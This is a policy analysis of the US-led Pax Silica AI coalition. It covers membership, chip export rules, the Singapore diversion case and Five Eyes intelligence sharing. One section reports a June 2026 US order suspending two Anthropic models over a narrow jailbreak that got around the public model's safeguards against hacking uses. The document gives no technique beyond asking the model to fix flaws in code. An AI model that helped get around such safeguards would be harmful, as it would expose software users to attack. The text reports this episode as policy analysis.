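Governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington. In the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy, they express a "desire to pursue an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". They support rules that help companies test and sell AI, plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and hope to attract private money for data centres. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly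 export our AI stack", meaning all the technology from chips to applications. The statement includes no funding amounts or deadlines, and it does not mention export controls or checking AI models for dangerous abilities. This fits the view of Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs the initiative, who told the summit that governments should treat AI as an opportunity first and not mainly as something to restrict, The National reported.

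The Pax Silica Declaration is older and more demanding. Its first signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full text. The signatories want to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure them. They see a need to coordinate enforcement of their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control by countries or entities of concern". They also seek to keep the data centres, cables and other networks they build out of the control of such countries and entities.

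In return, they "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) noted that this promise had no licensing requirements attached yet. The promise also gives partners no right to that access. In June 2026, the month of the second summit, the US Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic cut off access to its two newest models for all foreign users, including those in partner countries.

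The Declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or name an entity of concern. It has no control list, budget or procedure for admitting or expelling members, and no rule against joining other groups.

The innermost ring consists of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Most of the declaration, which Tulsa Today published in full from a State Department release, defines what the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, knowledge and production equipment whose theft would give hostile actors "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage". Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems and communications networks on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories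 call protecting both "a shared endeavor".

These definitions are too broad for a customs officer to apply. An exporter cannot use them to work out whether it needs a licence, as it can with the numerical thresholds in the EU's control list. The ten also did not agree on a name for the technology; according to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence" for some of them.

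The ten also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department lists five proposed subjects:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation across all the layers of AI technology
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

None of the five groups has export controls as its stated subject, and members already emphasise different things. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes the groups' job as protecting technology and infrastructure. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* highlights the group that would create hubs to attract AI investment. If every signatory joined every group, the ten governments would have to fill 50 seats.

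Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, a late-November editorial in The Standard, still described ten signatories. This inner ring already includes the home countries of the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, so its members could in principle agree on a common limit on exporting it. They could not do the same for the most advanced lithography machines without the Netherlands and Germany.

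The inner rings cover more sensitive subjects, but their commitments are hardly more legally binding. A government can honour the AI Opportunity Statement without taking any action. For a signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration, hiring an "entity of concern" to run a national data centre would go against the declaration, but the members have agreed no penalty. The San Francisco signatories have agreed to work together on protecting technology, but any limits they settle on will still need national laws. Within a day of the signing, the US Commerce Department moved on its own authority to restrict remote use of advanced AI chips through foreign data centres.

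### Who gets in

The State Department initially planned to seek agreements with eight states, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Moves to Deepen Minerals Supply in AI Race With China* (2025). Six of them signed at the first summit, followed by the United Arab Emirates early in 2026 and the Netherlands in June. India, which was not among the eight, had signed by March. Ten more countries joined in the week of the second summit, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and Italy joined on 31 July.

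Democracy does not explain which countries have joined. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies without competitive national elections, and Kazakhstan is an authoritarian republic. Canada and Mexico, both neighbours and trading partners of the United States, had still not joined after the June summit, though Canada had attended the first summit as a guest. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists their absence among the main criticisms of the initiative.

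Capability better explains the membership. An Atlantic Council analysis argues that Washington picked members for what they add to the supply chain. Besides chipmaking and mining countries, they include Israel and the United Kingdom, which have niches in chip design; Singapore, a hub for data connections; and Sweden, which makes 5G equipment. Kazakhstan also fits this pattern because it has large mineral reserves.

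But capability does not explain why Canada and Mexico are missing. The Elcano Royal Institute names Canada among the countries where mineral extraction and refining are concentrated, and Mexico among those that package and test chips. The institute also attributed India's absence from the first group to its lack of cutting-edge capabilities. India soon joined, and the Atlantic Council attributed its membership to its engineers and growing mineral processing. Capability does not predict much about membership if it can explain both India's absence and its later inclusion, and if almost any country has a mine, a port or some engineers to offer.

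Funding is the best explanation for the Gulf states' membership. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three members have made funding commitments through their sovereign wealth funds. But Kazakhstan and the Philippines joined largely to attract investment, so the ability to provide funding doesn't explain membership in general either.

Most of the early members therefore belong because of their capabilities, and a few because of their money. Canada and Mexico have at least one of these, so their absence probably has more to do with their relations with Washington or their own reluctance. States outside the group have not necessarily been refused. The Netherlands, for example, stayed out for six months despite repeated American overtures.

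Taiwan passes the capability test more clearly than almost any signatory, but the diplomatic consequences of making it a signatory have outweighed the importance of its factories. It was a guest at the first summit, and the Atlantic Council calls it a "nonsignatory partner".

### The European Union signs

The European Commission signed the Declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026, so analyses from that spring that describe the EU as a guest are out of date on that point. Washington may still want to keep the EU's role small, as those analyses also said. The Elcano Royal Institute argued that the United States prefers to deal with European governments one by one, and several of them have signed separately from the EU. Italy's government regards its own signature as complementary to the EU's, according to Decode39's *Italy signs the Pax Silica Declaration*.

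The Commission presented its signature as a step towards European technological independence. It had just adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's semiconductor supply. But infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish version of an article by the French site Mediapart, calls the EU's new position an advanced form of vassalage. It quotes Benjamin Bürbaumer, a political scientist in Bordeaux, who argues that the United States wants to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to customers who can pay.

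The text does not oblige the EU to do anything, and the Dutch continued to oppose American policy after they signed, so "vassalage" is an overstatement. The critics' argument about Europe as a customer is stronger, because Europe is a large market for American chips and models but the EU got no guarantee of supply by signing. The EU is no less dependent on American companies than before, although it now has a forum where it can raise that concern.

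### What the initiative has built

Bean found few tangible results after the June summit. The three main projects deal with shipping, mineral processing and investment, and none had produced much by late November.

In June, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. According to The National, it would verify cargo, assess its risk with AI and process approved shipments faster. Bean calls it a pilot, with a second phase that would extend to India, parts of Latin America and some countries outside Pax Silica, such as Indonesia. Tracking shipments in real time could also help officials notice when controlled chips leave their declared route, in which case Pax Pass might do more for export controls than any promise in the three texts. Bean mentions a request to the US Congress for $50 billion, but that figure needs confirmation because it is implausibly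 large for a cargo-screening pilot.

The second project is a manufacturing hub in New Clark City, in the Philippine province of Tarlac, where companies would process nickel and other minerals into materials and components for chips and AI. Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026) gives the size as 1,620 hectares, or about 4,000 acres. Bean's figure of 40,000 acres probably has an extra zero. On 20 November President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that "there is no deal yet" and that his government had signed nothing.

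Students oppose the hub because they fear it will draw the Philippines further into the rivalry between the United States and China. Indigenous Aeta groups and environmental campaigners worry that it will take ancestral land and push out farmers. Marcos replied that there were no specific provisions to protest yet, and that the site would have no data centres. The Philippine ambassador to Washington, Jose Manuel Romualdez, expects the project to need a law, with public hearings in Congress, as reported in the Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026). Hearings would give the protesters a formal place to object and could delay or change the project.

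If the hub opens, it will address a weakness in the group's mineral supply. According to the Atlantic Council, Australia and India cannot meet the group's mineral needs alone. The Standard cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. A nickel plant would not reduce dependence on China for gallium, graphite or rare earths. The Atlantic Council proposes a common fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the minerals, including some outside Pax Silica.

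The investor consortium, which Helberg announced in March, might pay for such plants. Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates as intended investors. Neither Bean nor The National gives a total, and Bean was still waiting for firm announcements. Among the smaller efforts, the Foundry School Initiative, with Stanford University, is meant to provide courses for AI workers, and signatories can get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. However, the Atlantic Council points out that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that will sell those products under the US government's export programme. The Emirates have proposed a system for checking where advanced American chips are and who controls them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

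Most of this work is hub-and-spoke, meaning the United States signs a common text with everyone and then arranges projects with individual partners. Bean sees this as an advantage because each partner can contribute what it does best. Adding members also does not slow the others down, since Kazakhstan, for example, has no vote on a factory in the Philippines. The drawback is that partners have few projects with one another, so almost every project has to wait for Washington.

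Bean suggested that by its first anniversary, on 12 December 2026, the initiative should be able to show investments, agreements to buy minerals, building work or money in the US budget. Three weeks before that date, the Philippine hub had none of these. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* similarly recommends that Australia choose a few supply chains and negotiate purchase and investment deals that reduce companies' risk. It predicts that these deals will matter more than the number of signatories.

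### Choosing between Washington and Beijing

On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. Its government hoped for investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became one of the 29 founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China leads from Shanghai.

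In August, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement (Martina, 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). Its main argument was that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Under the draft, no signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration could also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not mention China, but a US official confirmed its purpose to Reuters, saying of the recipients that "you can't have it both ways".

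There is no public evidence that the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not learn when it would be sent, and the department refused to comment. Some headlines overstated the facts, including IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides*, whose article describes an unsent draft. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported only that Washington was "signaling" that Kazakhstan might have to choose. The Standard still placed Kazakhstan in both groups in late November. Washington may have delivered the message privately, but if so, it has not enforced it.

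*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published on 22 October by the British defence think tank RUSI, identified Kazakhstan as the only state that had joined both. Singapore wants to work with both American and Chinese AI systems, according to The Standard, but it has not joined China's organisation.

The first argument for exclusivity is about trust. The official who spoke to Reuters doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while supporting a Chinese plan for another. US officials also argue that overlapping commitments could weaken common export controls and technical standards, according to IBTimes UK. If Pax Silica's members start exchanging the names of smugglers or the weak points of their ports, a government with close ties to China could pass them on, or feel pressure to do so. Martina adds a more adversarial motive,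 which is to deny China the minerals and other resources it needs to compete in AI.

Kazakhstan belongs to both for practical reasons. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and it wants AI to become another export industry, but it cannot supply the technology itself. According to RUSI, both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. An American developer, Firebird, is a partner in a planned $10 billion data-centre project with 100,000 AI chips. China supplies other parts of the country's AI systems. Kazakhstan also wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told a conference in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, and Marcos used almost the same argument for joining Pax Silica.

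Other partners also have doubts about relying on the United States. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners, in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The political scientist Ian Bremmer supports Pax Silica but questions the demand that states choose between it and China's organisation. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he argues that many governments already fear depending too much on the United States, and that President Trump's policies may not last. A state that left China's organisation to please this administration might find the next one less interested in Pax Silica.

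A strict rule would also be awkward for closer allies. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. VOA reported that the United States was also discussing AI safety with China that week. Holding talks is different from joining a rival organisation, but under the draft letter, states would have had to guess which Chinese initiatives counted as "duplicative".

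The threat would work only if membership is worth more to a state than what it must give up to meet the condition, as in Nordhaus's climate club. Pax Silica offers its members shared investment opportunities, but it has few finished projects, so Kazakhstan would lose little at present if it were expelled. Losing American chips would hurt it a great deal, and Washington can refuse export licences whether or not a country belongs to Pax Silica. The United States would lose something too, because it would push away a supplier of minerals that it recruited to reduce its own dependence on China.

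The case for exclusivity is much stronger in the inner ring than in the outer ones. The San Francisco signatories, which do not include Kazakhstan, may soon share information that could help a smuggler or a hostile intelligence service. Washington could ask states to leave China's organisation before they join the groups that handle such information, and let the rest mine, process and ship minerals with whomever they like. It would need written entry rules for each ring, which Pax Silica does not yet have.

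## Which allies get advanced chips and frontier models

The signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration promised to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. In practice this mostly means Nvidia's chips and the models of a few American companies. Partners cannot easily replace either, and Washington can withhold both through export controls, so access is the main club benefit that an AI coalition can offer. As in the club model described earlier, members will stay only if this access is worth more to them than what they would save by leaving. They also have to believe that they will still have access next year, and recent American policy has given them reason to doubt this.

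The simplest way for a government to grant access is to let companies ship chips to a partner country without a licence. It can also sort countries into tiers with different rules, or set a quota on the computing power each country may import. It can approve companies instead of countries, so that a well-run operator can build in a place the exporter does not fully trust. Two governments can also strike a deal in which one promises security measures or investment and the other promises chips. In January 2025 the United States combined all of these approaches in one regulation.

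### The three tiers of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In its preamble, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also wanted partners to share the benefits of AI, provided they kept the technology secure.

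A more immediate worry was that Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies.

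The framework required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees. The top tier was the United States and the 18 partners that BIS (2025) listed: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company headquartered in one of these places could receive chips there without a licence, after certifying once that it would not pass them on to prohibited users.

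Officials would normally refuse licences for the bottom tier, which contained China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under American arms embargoes. The middle tier contained the remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Officials would normally approve licences for a middle-tier country until its total imports for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP), and refuse them after that. TPP is a measure of peak computing power that the EU's control list also uses, and the cap was enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A country that gave the US government security assurances could have its cap raised, up to double. Small buyers could each get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

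The top tier differed from the list of US allies. It included Taiwan and Ireland, which have no defence treaty with the United States, but left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, and 17 of the EU's 27 member states. Of the nine partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, five would have been in the middle tier: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

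The framework also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Approved data-centre operators could store these weights in top-tier countries, or elsewhere in secure facilities run by top-tier companies. They could also let foreign customers use a model over the internet, which leaves the weights with the operator.

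### The limits on an operator with 100,000 chips

Large data-centre operators could avoid the country caps by obtaining approval from BIS. Companies from the top tier could apply for universal approval, which let them build in any country outside the bottom tier, as long as most of their computing power stayed in trusted places. Suppose an American cloud company with universal approval owns 100,000 identical chips. These limits would apply:

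| Location | Largest share of the company's computing power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 50,000 |
| Outside the top tier | 25% | 25,000 |
| In any one country outside the top tier | 7% | 7,000 |

The 25,000 chips counted towards the 50,000, so a company that used its full middle-tier allowance could put only another 25,000 in countries such as Japan or Germany. It would also have to spread its middle-tier chips across at least four countries, because three could take only 21,000. A French company with the same fleet would face the second and third limits but not the first, which applied only to American companies, so it could keep all its chips in France.

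The limits are shares of total TPP, which equal shares of chips only when every chip has the same TPP. Suppose half of the 100,000 chips are an older model rated at 16,000 TPP each and the other half are a newer model rated at 32,000. The total is 2.4 billion TPP, and 7 percent of that is 168 million. The company could install 10,500 of the older chips in one middle-tier country, or 5,250 of the newer ones.

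A Polish company could not get universal approval, but it could apply for national approval, which covered one country at a time. The limit rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) converts the final figure to 320,000 advanced chips. At that conversion rate, the company could have had 100,000 chips in Poland by the end of 2025. Without approval, those chips would have slightly exceeded Poland's entire cap even if Washington had doubled it.

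Approval was therefore worth more to a middle-tier company than any increase in the cap its government could get. In return, the company had to meet American cybersecurity standards, report its chips and customers twice a year, stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and accept inspections. Its government also needed an arrangement with the United States, and if either government ended it, the company could lose its approval.

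### Objections and withdrawal

The tiers disadvantaged some allied companies because of where they were headquartered. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies in the middle tier, compares the framework to Allied rationing in the First World War. It warns that importers without approval would have to race one another for their country's quota.

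The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said they were concerned about limits on some member states and that the United States should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. The division was especially awkward in a single market, because a German company could have needed an American licence to send chips to its Polish subsidiary even though EU law would have let it send them freely.

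The American chip industry objected too. Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that they would waste America's technological lead (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, replied in effect that the rules would build a trusted group of countries that the United States could share AI widely with. Nvidia stood to lose sales, so its opposition is weak evidence about security. But it was right that companies unable to buy American chips would have more reason to look for Chinese ones.

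The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials stopped enforcing it immediately but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

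Older controls remained, including licence requirements for most of the Middle East and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes three pieces of guidance that BIS issued at the same time. BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US law, told them to be suspicious of foreign data centres that train models for Chinese customers, and advised them on how to prevent smuggling.

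Poland and other allies that had not needed licences before 2025 were better off without the framework. The effect on the Gulf states was less clear. They lost a published quota and conditions under which their companies could exceed it, and went back to negotiating. Two days after the withdrawal, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus there. A deal like this can be more generous than a quota, but other states cannot tell what they would have to offer to get the same terms.

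### Selling the whole stack

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for particular countries or regions. The government then picks some packages to support with diplomacy and federal financing, such as loans or guarantees.

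Whereas the framework limited what partners could buy, the programme helps American companies sell them more and tries to make American technology the standard abroad. It does not give buyers a right to chips. The president's order requires every package to comply with export controls, so a country could welcome a supported package and still have to wait for a licence. The order does not bar foreign companies from the consortia, although the Atlantic Council took them to be excluded. In February 2026 the government also announced a National Champions Initiative to bring partner countries' AI companies into the American packages. If it works as planned, a Korean AI company, for example, could help supply a package.

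### Renting chips in a third country

Neither the older controls nor the exports programme closed the gap that Patel had described. BIS addressed it in a rule issued on 15 or 16 November 2026 (accounts differ), which took effect on 19 November.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. About 750 H100 chips provide that much, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the framework would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence.

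Suppose a Dutch data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Chinese-owned company. Its suppliers now need a licence to send it more chips, even though 92 percent of its capacity serves other customers. The rule also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre had no large Chinese customers when it bought its chips and takes one on later, it needs American permission for the change of use. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue doing so. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

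Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not give a supplier enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. Suppliers also have to look beyond the immediate customer, because a Singaporean company might rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

The second part of the rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports each month. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. The third part requires chip factories to get a licence before releasing certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer.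 Israeli designers cannot use the ordinary route to recognition, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

Singapore, Israel and the Emirates had all signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Here is how the two American rules treat them and two other allies:

| Partner | Framework of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Top tier, no cap | No licence for ordinary shipments |
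| Poland | Middle tier, capped | No licence for ordinary shipments |
| Israel | Middle tier, capped | No licence for ordinary shipments, but obstacles for its chip designers |
| Singapore | Middle tier, capped | Licence, unless the buyer is American |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle tier, capped | Licence, unless all parties are preapproved |

The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies in all five. It is milder than a quota for most allied data centres, because they can buy as many American chips as they like if they keep their Chinese business small. Singapore is worse off than the United Kingdom under both rules, although it was one of the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica.

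The exemption for American buyers is the hardest part to defend to a partner. The economist Ramkishen Rajan noted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that two companies in the same Singapore building could face different rules because of where their headquarters are. Singtel, a local telecoms company, must get a licence for the chips in its AI service, even though the service is only for customers in Singapore, many of them public agencies. If BIS is worried about smuggling, Singtel's customers should matter more than its nationality. American investigators can more easily reach a company with American headquarters, but that is a reason for different checks, not a full exemption from licensing.

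It is also unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate remote access to computing power. BIS used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. If a court finds that BIS needs that law, the rule could stop applying after allies have changed their own policies to match it.

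### Singapore's response

The day after the announcement, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use AI chips, The Straits Times reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that used the country to get around them.

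Washington had been alarmed that Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore while only 1 percent of its chips were in use there. Wong also explained that companies bought most of the chips through Singapore offices and had them sent directly elsewhere. This accounts for the gap but does not show where the chips ended up. Washington accuses Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Chen's *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* cites reports that value the allegedly diverted chips at $7.5 billion or more.

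The Megaspeed case also shows how poorly two friendly governments can share information about smuggling. Singapore began investigating the company in February 2025. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said her government learned that BIS was also interested in Megaspeed only around June, when American officials asked to inspect the company's goods. Singapore then sought information from Supermicro, an American server maker, and received very little, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. If the two governments had shared information in February, they might have stopped some shipments. A licence requirement gives BIS a record of what enters Singapore, but tracing what leaves still depends on Singapore's police and customs officers.

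### Nineteen days without two models

Access to models differs from access to chips because a company can cut off a foreign user of its model in minutes. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 was for a limited group and was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed.

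On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unless they had a licence. The order also covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

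Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said this was the only way to be sure of complying. Online services do not normally know their users' citizenship, and many people use a model through other companies' software. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow one, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company found that the method had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, according to The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026). The government has published no detailed account, so outsiders cannot judge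 how serious the danger was. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the warning came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon.

The restrictions ended in stages. In late June the department let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 went only to a vetted set of American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Around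 the same time, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and said this should not become the usual practice.

For allies, the order's most important feature was that it did not distinguish them from anyone else, so a British hospital lost access on the same terms as a Chinese company. The Diffusion Framework, for all its faults, made allowances for allies. It let top-tier companies store the weights of advanced models and exempted their permanent foreign staff from the rules on access to weights inside a company. Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger in this case, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Export law let the department act quickly, but it was designed to stop technology from leaving the country, not to recall a faulty product.

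None of the three Pax Silica texts gives a partner the right to advance warning of such an order or an exemption from it. The staged return suggests one possible arrangement. Washington already had a way to choose trusted American organisations for early access to Mythos 5, and it could use it to approve allied power companies, banks and hospitals in advance. This would also serve American interests. When an American bank finds a flaw and its software supplier fixes it, a bank in Warsaw that uses the same software also becomes safer. But American organisations are unlikely to examine software that only European utilities use.

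### How much access to give

Wide access strengthens allies and earns money that American companies can spend on research. It also gives partners a benefit they could lose. A state that buys few American chips has little reason to offer inspections. Singapore's offer to allow them fits this argument, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because Singapore had already allowed an American check on Megaspeed in June 2025, well before the new rule.

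The main risk is leakage, and its size depends on the form of access. A smuggled chip keeps working for years, and stolen weights can be copied without limit. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, and the company can watch for misuse and close the account. Online use is therefore the easiest to offer widely, while sharing weights calls for the most caution. Chips in an allied data centre fall in between. Their owner can keep them outside China and still rent computing time on them to a Chinese company, so checks on customers reduce the risk more than a national quota would.

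Washington gets the most leverage from access it can easily withdraw, but that access is also worth less to the buyer. Suppose a utility gains 10 more units of value a year from the best American model than from a weaker one it could run on its own computers. If it would lose 100 units in a sudden three-week cut-off, it should choose the weaker model once it puts the chance of a cut-off above 10 percent a year. Before June 2026, a cautious manager might have put that chance at 1 percent. Few would now, and some middle powers are already looking for ways to depend less on American suppliers.

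Rules on chips can have the same effect if they look like a demand to take sides. Okun and Viterale warn in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that Beijing could punish companies for obeying the American rule, as it threatened to do in May 2025 over American restrictions on Huawei's chips. A data centre in Malaysia would then be caught between two governments, as ASML could be over servicing. It may replace its American chips if they bring in less revenue than its Chinese customers do.

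The United States could reduce these drawbacks without giving up control. It could let any company in a partner country qualify for licence-free chips by meeting published rules on customers and security, as the framework's approval system tried to do, but without national quotas or an exemption for companies headquartered in America. For models, it could promise allies a short notice period, except in emergencies, and limit an order to the dangerous feature where the developer can isolate it. These promises would slow its response to a real threat, but they would also make access more valuable to allies, which Washington needs if it wants them to limit their own exports in return.

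## Sharing secrets and military AI: Five Eyes, AUKUS and NATO

To get early access to a powerful AI model, or a warning before the United States withdraws one, an ally must be able to receive and protect American secrets. The five intelligence partners known as Five Eyes share the most secrets. Three of them, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, also develop military technology together through AUKUS. NATO's 32 members share fewer secrets, but their armed forces have to be able to fight together.

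### One report and three readers

Suppose a US intelligence agency reads the messages of a foreign hacking group and learns that the group is trying to steal the weights of a frontier model. The hackers plan to get in through a company that maintains cooling systems for data centres in the United States, Britain and Germany. The agency classifies its report as secret because readers could work out that the agency has access to the group's messages.

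The author also decides which countries may see the report. The marking NOFORN bars all foreigners from seeing it, while another marking releases it to the rest of Five Eyes. In this example, the agency sends the report to its British counterpart. Under a 1961 security agreement, each government gives the other's secrets about the same protection as its own. The rules cover how officials store a document, which networks may carry it and who may read it.

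The British reader needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check. The reader must also need this report for their work, a condition called need-to-know. A colleague with the same clearance who works on Russian submarines would not be allowed to see the report.

The British official notices that the cooling company has German customers and wants to warn the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. An official there is cleared for documents marked *geheim*, the German equivalent of secret, and has good reason to read the report. Britain is still not allowed to pass it on, because under originator control, the government that produced a piece of intelligence decides who else receives it, even after sharing a copy.

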